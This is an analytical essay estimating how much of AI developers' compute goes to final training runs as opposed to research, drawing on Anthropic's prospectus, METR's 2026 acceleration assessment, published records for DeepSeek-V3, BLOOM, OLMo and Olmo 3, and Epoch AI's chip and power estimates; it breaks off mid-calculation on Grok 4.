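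Even the development total is approximate. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it splits the cost between training, research and serving. The same chips may answer customers' queries at busy times and generate attempts for reinforcement learning at quiet ones, so the accountants need a rule for dividing the cost, including the cost of idle time. If a tenth of the fleet stood idle on average, charging that time to research instead of serving would shift $0.9 billion between the two categories.

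Tom's Hardware's $5.93 billion also includes all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, from writing code for experiments, which is part of development, to unrelated work such as summarising contracts for the finance department. Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily, so the unrelated share could be substantial, but there is no way to estimate it from the published figures.

Anthropic's spending is also hard to convert into an amount of computing. The company uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and it doesn't disclose how much of each. It records the cost of contracted capacity when that capacity becomes available, whether or not the chips are busy, and pays more per unit for the short-term compute it buys when demand exceeds supply. A dollar could therefore buy quite different amounts of computing in different parts of the fleet. Outside estimates of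 the fleet's size from Epoch AI combine research, training and inference, so they don't show how much goes to each.

One can still ask what Anthropic's final runs would have cost if it resembled OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose estimated shares range from 9.6% to 22.6%. Applied to $5.93 billion, these give

0.096 × $5.93 billion ≈ $0.57 billion and 0.226 × $5.93 billion ≈ $1.34 billion

for the half-year. At $2.12 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI, that would pay for roughly 4 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is only an illustration. It assumes the share that one would like to know, and Anthropic probably doesn't pay H100 rental prices for most of its chips.

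The illustration is mainly useful for judging other guesses. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, speculated that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ FLOP to train Mythos, a large model it released in spring 2026. At the same price and utilisation, that run would take about 700 million chip-hours and cost about $1.5 billion. If Anthropic had spent all of that in the first half of 2026, it would be 25% of the $5.93 billion. But much of the training must have happened earlier, since the model was released in the spring. If the whole cost fell in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic's total bill was about $5 billion, Mythos would have taken around half of development compute.

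That would put Anthropic well above the other three companies, but the evidence is weak. Greenblatt inferred the 10²⁷ from Anthropic's overall supply of compute, which required some view of how much of that supply a single run could take, so his figure can't also be used to test the share. The cost is also uncertain, because training in an 8-bit format at the same utilisation would halve it. The calculation does show that a share far above 22.6% would fit within Anthropic's published totals, at least for a half-year that contained one very large run.

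Unreleased models make the final-run share still harder to determine. METR's report covers three models that Anthropic had not released, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Some of the computing for the first of them may well have taken place in the first half of the year. If so, the share for that period would rise if Anthropic later released the model. Even with complete records, analysts could therefore calculate different shares for the first half of 2026, depending on whether they did so before or after the release.

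### The measure Anthropic proposed in September

In September 2026, a month before the prospectus, Anthropic proposed three kinds of measurement to help outsiders judge how fast companies are developing AI. One would track how much compute a company devotes to AI research and development, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The other two would cover how much of the research AI carries out and how closely people oversee AI agents.

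The 26% figure in the headlines is the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if Claude can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did at least large pieces of work under close human direction on more than 90% of the research, including the 26%. Both figures are shares of research work and don't measure how Anthropic divides its chips. Engadget gives no percentage for the compute measure, either for research as a whole or for frontier training runs.

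Outsiders can already estimate from the prospectus that all research compute makes up about two-thirds of spending or more. A measure published by the company would probably be close to that estimate, but publishing it regularly would still be an improvement. The company could state it in chip-hours or FLOP instead of dollars, leave out internal use unrelated to research, and let a third party check the numbers.

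It would not show the final-run share, though, unless the company broke it down further. A developer could go from using a tenth of its research compute on final runs to using half, without changing the research total. Anyone using the measure in an agreement to slow development would have to decide whether such a change matters. Also reporting the compute of the largest few runs in each period would show the change, and would cover large models that the company never released.

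### What METR saw

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its main purpose was to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI doing research. That required more compute data than any outsider had previously reported seeing at the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of what it received, which includes:

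- training compute "in many relevant domains", along with historical data on pretraining and reinforcement learning
- improvements in utilisation and in the efficiency of inference
- spending over time on running AI agents inside the company
- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- headcount, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff

METR also considered whether a shortage of compute for experiments, as distinct from training, might slow progress, so it probably had some information about experiments too. Somebody inside Anthropic with this kind of data could likely calculate the final-run share directly. METR was trying to answer a different question, and its published conclusions about compute concern growth and bottlenecks.

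Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests for data and excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews. Much more is missing from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, while METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as well as the detailed description of the data.

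### Training compute and the acceleration

METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

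METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the change. This claim is only about the growth rate, so training compute could still have risen steeply throughout and produced a good part of each year's improvement.

A simplified example shows why steady growth can't explain the change. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's score. If training compute quadruples every year, it adds

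10 × log₁₀ 4 ≈ 6 points

in the first year and another 6 in the second. For compute to add 12 points in a year, it would have to grow sixteenfold, because doubling the gain means squaring the growth factor. METR saw Anthropic's actual figures and found no increase in growth that could account for the faster improvement.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had suggested that Mythos might owe its jump in ability to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Greenblatt also thought that scaled-up or improved pretraining was a large part of the explanation. METR's finding counts against compute as the cause of the acceleration over the whole year. Todd's idea about Mythos could still be right, since one model can get an unusually large run even if the trend across all models doesn't steepen.

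Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though METR stresses how uncertain this is. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the finding about compute, because Anthropic can count its chips but nobody can directly observe how fast its researchers would have worked without Claude.

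The finding's implications for the final-run share are less clear. Spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If final runs began at 10% of that total, fourfold growth in spending on them would have lowered their share to 8%, and sixfold growth would have raised it to 12%. Either growth rate could be the continuation of an old trend. METR found that the growth rate of training compute didn't rise enough to explain the acceleration, but the public version doesn't give that rate.

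Total compute spending is a poor guide to the size of training runs over a period as short as a quarter. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's compute bill rose by about two-thirds between the first and second quarters of 2026, but its training runs may not have grown as quickly. Some of the extra capacity probably went to customers, since revenue more than doubled in the same quarter, and some may have gone to experiments.

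METR also found no convincing evidence that limits on training compute, experiment compute, data or algorithms would stop further progress within twelve months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether plentiful chips or more efficient experiments led METR to this conclusion.

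### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that disclosing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR had raised.

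METR said that the public must now rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public received a verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts that the access required them. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without revealing it to competitors. The Indian Express reports that other critics see a contradiction between Anthropic's warnings about dangerous AI and its own contribution to speeding up AI development.

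McCandlish's argument is strongest for technical details, such as which change to the training method made it more efficient, and weaker for broad totals. A rival that knew Anthropic spent, say, 15% of its development compute on final runs would learn something about Anthropic's strategy, but not how to reproduce its results. The roadmap objection therefore hardly applies to such a number, though the commercial objection still does.

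There is also some evidence that Anthropic's omissions can change a reader's impression. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research below a factor of two, which is its early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from the private report's own numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. The public wording was not false, but it did not show how close the estimate was to the threshold.

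Compute also matters to that threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy defines the doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than something like more staff or more compute, causes a substantial part of the doubling. METR's finding about training compute therefore removes one of the main reasons Anthropic could have given for not counting a doubling.

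On 10 November Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Eight days earlier, it had warned that in the past it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner points out that Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material missing from METR's public report, so readers can't assess the basis for the decision.

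McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks". It had not appeared a week later. Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had, however, promised further reports in the amended prospectus and more on acceleration in the documentation for its new model, Mythos 5.2. It has not committed to including a breakdown of compute in any of them.

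## Published records of open models

Developers who let anyone download a model's parameters often publish how many chip-hours its training run used. A few also publish the chip-hours used in earlier experiments, which lets readers calculate the final run's share directly.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known figure of this kind comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the cost of each stage on Nvidia H800 chips:

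| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 96% of the chip-hours. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, which needed 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or a little under eight weeks in total. Context extension then trained the model on longer inputs, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. Post-training would have taken the whole cluster about two and a half hours. The last column is the chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2, so it isn't a record of what DeepSeek paid.

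Some people doubted these numbers, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions, but the hours are plausible. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining took

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That total, spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which has a peak twice as high, and utilisation measured against that peak is about 17%. Neither figure is implausibly high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different formula and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours. Its cost estimate is $2.9 million, roughly half of DeepSeek's, mainly because it prices a chip-hour at about $1.16.

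DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". DeepSeek mentions this only in the technical report's introduction, at the end of a paragraph about costs. The abstract gives the total as the requirement for V3's "full training", without qualification, so readers could easily mistake it for all the computing used to develop the model.

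That exclusion probably covers a lot of computing. V3 uses an attention mechanism and an arrangement of parameters that DeepSeek had developed and tested for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2. V3 also learned to reason partly from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series during post-training, and the $10,000 for that stage is almost certainly too small to include the cost of training that model.

Others then repeated the figure without mentioning what DeepSeek had left out. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models for other academic fields, for example, compares V3's $5.6 million with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for training GPT-4. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* makes a sounder comparison, between V3's 2.788 million H800-hours and the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Both are figures for training a released model. They suggest that V3's training was far more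 efficient, but they don't help establish what either company spent on research.

Meta had used a broader measure for an earlier model family. *LLaMA* (2023) estimates that Meta used 2,048 A100 chips for about five months to develop its models. DeepSeek's cluster also had 2,048 chips, but DeepSeek counted only the official training run for V3, which took about eight weeks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

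Calculating DeepSeek's final-run share requires knowing how much other computing it did, but the technical report describes only the cluster that trained V3. Running all year, those 2,048 chips provide 17.9 million chip-hours, of which V3 took 16%. If DeepSeek had no other chips and used the remaining hours for experiments, 16% would be its share for the year. The share would be lower if DeepSeek used more chips for research, and higher if it also trained other models for release. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but bans on shipments of advanced chips. That suggests chips were scarce, but it doesn't show how many DeepSeek had.

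### BLOOM and the early OLMo models

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters, built by more than a thousand researchers in a year-long project called BigScience. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and the project kept records of everything its members ran there. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, used these records to break down the project's energy use:

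| Work | Energy (MWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final 176-billion-parameter model | 433 | 37% |
| 104-billion-parameter model | 267 | 23% |
| 1-billion-parameter model | 159 | 14% |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 87 | 7% |
| 6-billion-parameter model | 52 | 4% |
| Other models | 64 | 6% |
| Data processing, benchmarking and similar work | 58 | 5% |
| Model evaluation | 43 | 4% |
| Total | 1,163 | 100% |

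Measured by energy, BLOOM's final-run share is 37%. Luccioni and colleagues could not track actual power for the whole final run, so they estimated its energy by multiplying its chip-hours by the chip's rated power of 400 watts. This approximation is reasonable because they had observed that the chips were nearly always busy.

The choice of unit makes a large difference. The final run took 1.08 million of the project's 3.46 million chip-hours, or 31%. But it ran on Nvidia's A100, while most of the other work ran on the older V100. An A100's 16-bit peak is about two and a half times a V100's. Converting the 2.2 million V100 hours at that rate makes them equal to 0.88 million A100 hours, and the final run's share becomes

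1.08 ÷ (1.24 + 0.88) ≈ 51%.

The same project's share is therefore 31% when measured in chip-hours, 37% in energy and about 51% in the arithmetic the chips could have done at full speed. These measures would differ in a similar way for a company that keeps its newest chips for its largest run and gives researchers the older ones.

BigScience also released some of the smaller models, including one with a billion parameters. If all the energy in that row went into the released version, counting it as a final run would raise the final runs' share of the energy from 37% to 51%. Some of it presumably went into trial runs, so the right figure is between the two. Luccioni and colleagues class the 104-billion-parameter model, which took almost a quarter of the energy, among the intermediate models that helped the project settle the design of the final one. So even a project with a single main goal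 ran an experiment more than half the size of its final run.

Luccioni and colleagues compare BLOOM with OPT, a model of nearly the same size from Meta. OPT's developers estimated that experiments, baselines and ablations roughly doubled its carbon footprint, which implies that the final training run accounted for about 50% of the total.

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers the Allen Institute for AI's own OLMo and OLMo 2 models in more detail. The largest had 13 billion parameters. The researchers logged the power drawn by one server in each run, at intervals of less than a second, and multiplied by the number of servers. Development comprised 813 runs, which tested ways of initialising the parameters, mixtures of data and training settings. These runs took 680,000 chip-hours and 459 MWh. About 70% of the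 environmental impact of development came from runs at the 7- and 13-billion-parameter sizes, so tests on smaller models accounted for at most about 30%.

Training the models themselves used 913 MWh, so development came to about half as much as training. That ratio is easy to misread. If development uses r times as much as the final runs, the final-run share is

1 ÷ (1 + r),

and with r = 0.5 that is 67%. The institute's own follow-up paper gets this wrong. Morrison and colleagues wrote in 2026 that development had been about 50% of *total* compute in the earlier work, when it had been about 50% of training and so a third of the total.

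Even 67% is a little high by the definition used here, because the 913 MWh includes 84 MWh used to train six models that the institute built for internal experiments and never released. Counting that energy as development lowers the share to 60%.

In chip-hours, the share before that correction is 59% of the project's total of 1.65 million. But the hours and the energy don't seem to cover the same runs. Dividing 913 MWh by the remaining 970,000 hours gives 941 watts per chip, while an H100 draws at most 700 watts, or 840 with the data centre's one-fifth overhead. This is probably because the hours omit a 7-billion-parameter model that the institute trained on LUMI, a supercomputer outside its own clusters. These records are only precise enough to put the share at about 60%.

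In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes at length how it built its small model SmolLM3. According to another writer's summary, *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, ablations and debugging took over 160,000 chip-hours, more than half as many as the final run on 11 trillion tokens. The final run therefore used somewhat under 67% of the combined chip-hours. This figure doesn't support the summary's claim that such work is "often the most expensive part of the entire project".

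### Olmo 3, where the share fell to 18%

For Olmo 3, the institute's next generation, the result was very different. Morrison and colleagues count 8.34 million H100-hours, of which the final runs took 1.49 million, or 17.8%. They also give the figures by stage:

| Stage | All chip-hours | Final runs | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 31.5% |
| Training on selected data, and tests of data mixtures | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 2.5% |
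| Fine-tuning on examples | 300,000 | 21,000 | 7.1% |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 2,000 | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 8.2% |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 17.8% |

These hours exclude the time the institute spent generating synthetic data on AMD chips. Carbon emissions provide a common unit that covers this work too, and the final runs produced about 16% of them, excluding emissions from manufacturing the chips.

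Reinforcement learning took 17% of all the chip-hours, but less than a tenth of that went into the released models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, explains that the theory of post-training is less developed than that of pretraining, so the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings to find what worked for a given base model. Pretraining at full size takes too much compute to repeat like that.

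Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth in development computing to the larger number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Their table supports this only in part, because the final-run share for pretraining alone was 31.5%, already about half of what the institute had measured for all its work on the earlier models. Including the other stages lowered the share further, to 17.8%. The team must also have done much more experimenting per final run within pretraining, or counted it more completely.

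The number of final runs probably contributed as well, because a developer who reuses one recipe for many models gets more final runs out of the same experiments. In the earlier accounts, 813 development runs were spread over at least seven released models, including several versions of the 7-billion-parameter one. For Olmo 3, the institute pretrained two base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and built the reasoning and instruction-following variants from them.

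Olmo 3 also shows how misleading a table like DeepSeek's can be. At $2 per chip-hour, the final runs cost just under $3 million, while all the H100 work cost $16.7 million. *Olmo 3* discusses DeepSeek's figure as an example of reporting a single dollar amount, but the institute reported elapsed time instead. Elapsed time better shows how long such a project occupies a cluster, but readers can't convert it into a share of computing power unless they also know how many chips were in use.

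Morrison and colleagues say that financial estimates for companies corroborate their result. Olmo 3's 17.8% lies between the estimates for Z.ai and MiniMax, but those estimates are so uncertain that a measured share of 10% or 25% would have agreed with them just as well. A stronger reason to take Olmo 3's share seriously is that it was measured, without assuming rents or utilisation. It shows that a modern project can use more than four-fifths of its chip-hours for development, but not that companies with a hundred times as much computing power do the same.

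### Facebook's fleet before chatbots

*Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook, now Meta, devoted about 10% of its whole AI fleet's power capacity to experimentation, 20% to training and 70% to inference. These figures predate the popularity of chatbots based on large language models. Google had a similar balance. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a finding that inference took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021.

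At Facebook, training took two-thirds of the computing power not used for inference. Much of that training consisted of routine updates, and some was further tuning of settings, so the 67% is not a final-run share. The company's fleet mostly ran models that rank posts and recommend content, which go out of date as people's behaviour changes. Facebook retrained the models behind its search service every hour and its translation models every week.

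The individual jobs were small too. Half of the production training jobs took no more than about three chip-days, and 99% took no more than 125. Half of the experiments took no more than 1.5 chip-days. By comparison, BLOOM's final run, which began months after Wu and colleagues published their paper, took about 45,000 chip-days.

Facebook's split is therefore a poor guide to a company like Anthropic, where the proportions were roughly reversed in early 2026. It is still a useful warning that a company can report a large share for "training" without having made any large training run.

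### Why companies may have lower shares

The older open projects have shares of roughly 40% to 60%, compared with estimates of 10% to 23% for the three companies. The gap probably reflects both how the projects worked and what they counted.

BigScience set out to build one main model in one year. Once the researchers had settled its design, they had little reason to continue experimenting. A company works on its next model while it trains the current one, and the next one is usually bigger. Suppose a company has BLOOM's proportions in every generation, with 63 units of development for every 37 in the final run, and each generation uses three times as much compute as the last. In a given year it completes one model's final run and does all the development for the next model. Its share for that year is

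37 ÷ (37 + 3 × 63) ≈ 16%.

The share measured over each model's life would still be 37%. This effect alone could explain most of the difference between BLOOM and the companies, although real projects overlap less neatly.

BigScience had an allocation of public machine time on Jean Zay, so every hour it spent on experiments left one less for the final model. A company that wants to run more experiments can rent more chips. BigScience would probably have run more tests if it could have done the same, though there is no direct evidence for this.

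Open projects can also run fewer experiments by borrowing from others. Most of the early OLMo models had an architecture similar to Meta's Llama, so the institute didn't have to rediscover everything that Meta had learned about it. Any record of the computing used for that research would be in Meta's accounts. Frontier developers can borrow less, because their competitors keep their best methods secret.

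The records also count development more narrowly than company accounts do. Luccioni and colleagues include BigScience's experiments on Jean Zay, but not any its members ran on other machines. Morrison and colleagues' 2025 paper concentrates on pretraining. MiniMax's research bills cover the whole company's work, including the hours when rented chips sat idle, and a record of completed runs leaves those hours out.

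Olmo 3 helps to separate these explanations. The institute was still a non-profit, published its methods and could learn from other open models, yet its share fell from about 60% to 18%, so openness alone doesn't produce a high share. The biggest changes were that the institute experimented more and that its record covered every stage of post-training. Frontier companies have even more stages to tune and more possible methods to test, so the 18% is a better guide to their share than the figures from BLOOM or the early OLMo models.

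## Checks from chips, power and data centres

Analysts can use the electricity a company's data centres can draw, satellite images of the buildings, and chip makers' sales to estimate how many chips the company runs. Multiplying that number by the hours in a year gives the company's total chip-hours for the year. A training run's share of those chip-hours doesn't depend on what they cost, so it is a useful check on shares calculated from spending.

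### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity over several years. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), gives 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Friar doesn't specify the date within each year, but an OpenAI chart that Epoch AI reproduces labels the same numbers as year-end values.

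Epoch AI converts power into chips by taking the power a server draws per chip and adding about 14% for networking and other computing equipment. An H100 then needs about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the H100's peak speed, so a megawatt of GB200s equals about 1,210 H100s. OpenAI's 1.9 GW would equal 1.3 million H100s if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200.

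OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow time for installation. It estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 (90% range 276,000 to 485,000) and 1.74 million at the end of 2025 (1.25 to 2.19 million). According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), these ranges come from Monte Carlo simulations, and some of the inputs are guesses. For 2023, rounding alone adds a lot of uncertainty, since a power figure of 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW.

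OpenAI may also have been counting the power of whole buildings, including cooling, instead of the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance. If so, OpenAI's fleet was up to about 30% smaller than these figures.

Epoch AI also estimated the fleet from OpenAI's cloud spending and typical rental prices. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, about 30% more than the estimate from power, which is still within the range of 297,000 to 773,000.

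### Satellite images and chip sales

For companies that don't publish their power capacity, analysts can look at the buildings. AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites have rows of cooling units outside, which satellites can photograph. Epoch AI identifies the type of unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove. The power of the computing equipment is then

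capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. It expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Mistakes can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was far too much for its size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another.

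By December 2026, Epoch AI's database of sites covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Adding up the known sites would miss a large part of most companies' capacity. Even with a perfect estimate for one site, it is often unclear who rents it.

Chip sales figures cover the whole world but don't show where the chips went. The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw over 10 GW, excluding the overheads of servers and buildings. Some are always in storage or waiting to be installed. The cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in early 2025, and later only weeks. Overheating also delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025.

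Anthropic's fleet is a good test of these methods because no single source establishes its size. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. A rival's estimate could easily be biased, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW, which gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Epoch AI also examined Project Rainier, the data centres Amazon built for Anthropic with its own Trainium2 chips. It estimates that the Indiana campus has 470,000 H100-equivalents and that a site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, has about 200,000.

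Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reports Amazon's figures of a million Trainium2 chips with a potential speed of 1.3 × 10²¹ operations per second. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives about 657,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's figure of 670,000 for two sites. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs, so a total above one million is believable.

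### GPT-4.5's share of chip-hours

The year-end figures make it possible to estimate OpenAI's chip-hours for 2024. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents, its average size over the year was

(386,000 − 103,000) ÷ ln(386,000 ÷ 103,000) ≈ 214,000.

Over the 8,784 hours of 2024, this comes to about 1.9 billion chip-hours. GPT-4.5's estimated 185 million chip-hours are about 10% of that. GPT-4.5 made up a smaller share of OpenAI's compute spending, about 6% ($0.39 billion of $6.8 billion).

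The two shares differ because they reflect different prices per chip-hour. Spending $6.8 billion on 1.9 billion chip-hours averages about $3.60 an hour, whereas the estimate for GPT-4.5 assumed $2.12. The same calculation for 2025, using Epoch AI's figures for chips and spending, gives much lower prices.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at the start of the year | 103,000 | 386,000 | 209,000 |
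| H100-equivalents at the end | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,190,000 |
| Chip-hours in the year | 1.9 billion | 7.9 billion | 4.9 billion |
| Compute spending | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Implied price per chip-hour | $3.60 | $2.10 | $1.40 |

OpenAI may have paid more than the market rate in 2024. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract was around $3 in 2023 and fell to a little over $2 during 2024, so a company with contracts from 2023 would have kept paying the old prices. If GPT-4.5's chips also cost $3.60 an hour, the run cost about $670 million, and its share of the spending rises to 10% as well.

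Some of the spending also paid for storage, ordinary servers and other things besides AI chips. Older chips push the average price up too. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's 8-bit peak, so one rented at $1.20 an hour costs about $3.80 per H100-equivalent hour. But Epoch AI's power figures imply that A100s supplied less than a fifth of OpenAI's capacity in 2024, so they can't have raised the average much. The $6.8 billion also includes $2 billion for research, a figure that rests on a guess about amortisation. If research is counted as $1 billion instead, the average price is $3.10.

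Alternatively, OpenAI may have had more chips than its power figures suggest. At $2.12 an hour, $6.8 billion buys 3.2 billion chip-hours. Supplying them would take an average of 365,000 H100-equivalents over the year, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of it. Even the top of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2024 gives only about 2.2 billion chip-hours and a share of 8.5%. The chart's labels rule out 0.6 GW being OpenAI's average capacity in 2024, which would have closed the gap.

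High prices are the better explanation, because the same method implies a price for 2025 that is close to market rents. GPT-4.5's share of OpenAI's compute was therefore probably closer to 10% than to 6%. Uncertainty about the run itself matters more than the choice between those two figures. Even if the 1.9 billion chip-hours are exactly right, the earlier ranges for the run's chips and duration give an 80% range of about 6% to 17%.

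This also affects the headline estimate for OpenAI. All of its final runs together cost about $480 million, or 226 million chip-hours at $2.12 each. If development took 74% of the chip-hours, as it did of the money, the final runs used about 16% of development compute rather than 9.6%. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its most capable models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper equipment. If development hours therefore cost more than average, the same spending bought fewer of them, and the final runs' share was somewhat higher still.

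GPT-4.5 took up a much larger share of OpenAI's fleet while it was training. Assuming steady growth, OpenAI had about 206,000 H100-equivalents in July 2024, halfway through the run, and a cluster of 63,200 H100s would have been 31% of them. A run of the same size in 2025 would have taken a little over 2% of that year's chip-hours.

Anthropic's implied price of $1.40 looks too low, although the company uses many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. It spent about 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, but had about three-quarters as much power capacity at the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests that much of this capacity may have arrived late in the year, in which case Anthropic had fewer than 4.9 billion chip-hours.

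Chip-hours also give a second estimate of Mythos's share of Anthropic's compute, based on the guess that training it took 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 700 million chip-hours. If its capacity grew steadily, Anthropic had about 3.5 billion chip-hours in the second half of 2025. Mythos would then have used 20% of them, or about a third of development compute if development had 60% of the hours. The calculation from spending gave around half of development compute. If Anthropic's capacity did arrive late, the share is somewhere between a third and a half. Both figures are well above the estimates for OpenAI.

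### Grok 4 and SpaceX's accounts

xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026 and now calls SpaceXAI, has trained its Grok models mainly at Colossus, a data centre it owns in Memphis. Colossus had 100,000 chips of the H100's generation by September 2024 and 200,000 by about February 2025. xAI released Grok 4 that July. Epoch AI puts its training at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lists it as the largest known run.

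If all 200,000 chips were H100s working at 35% of their 16-bit peak, a run of that size would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 7.2 million seconds,

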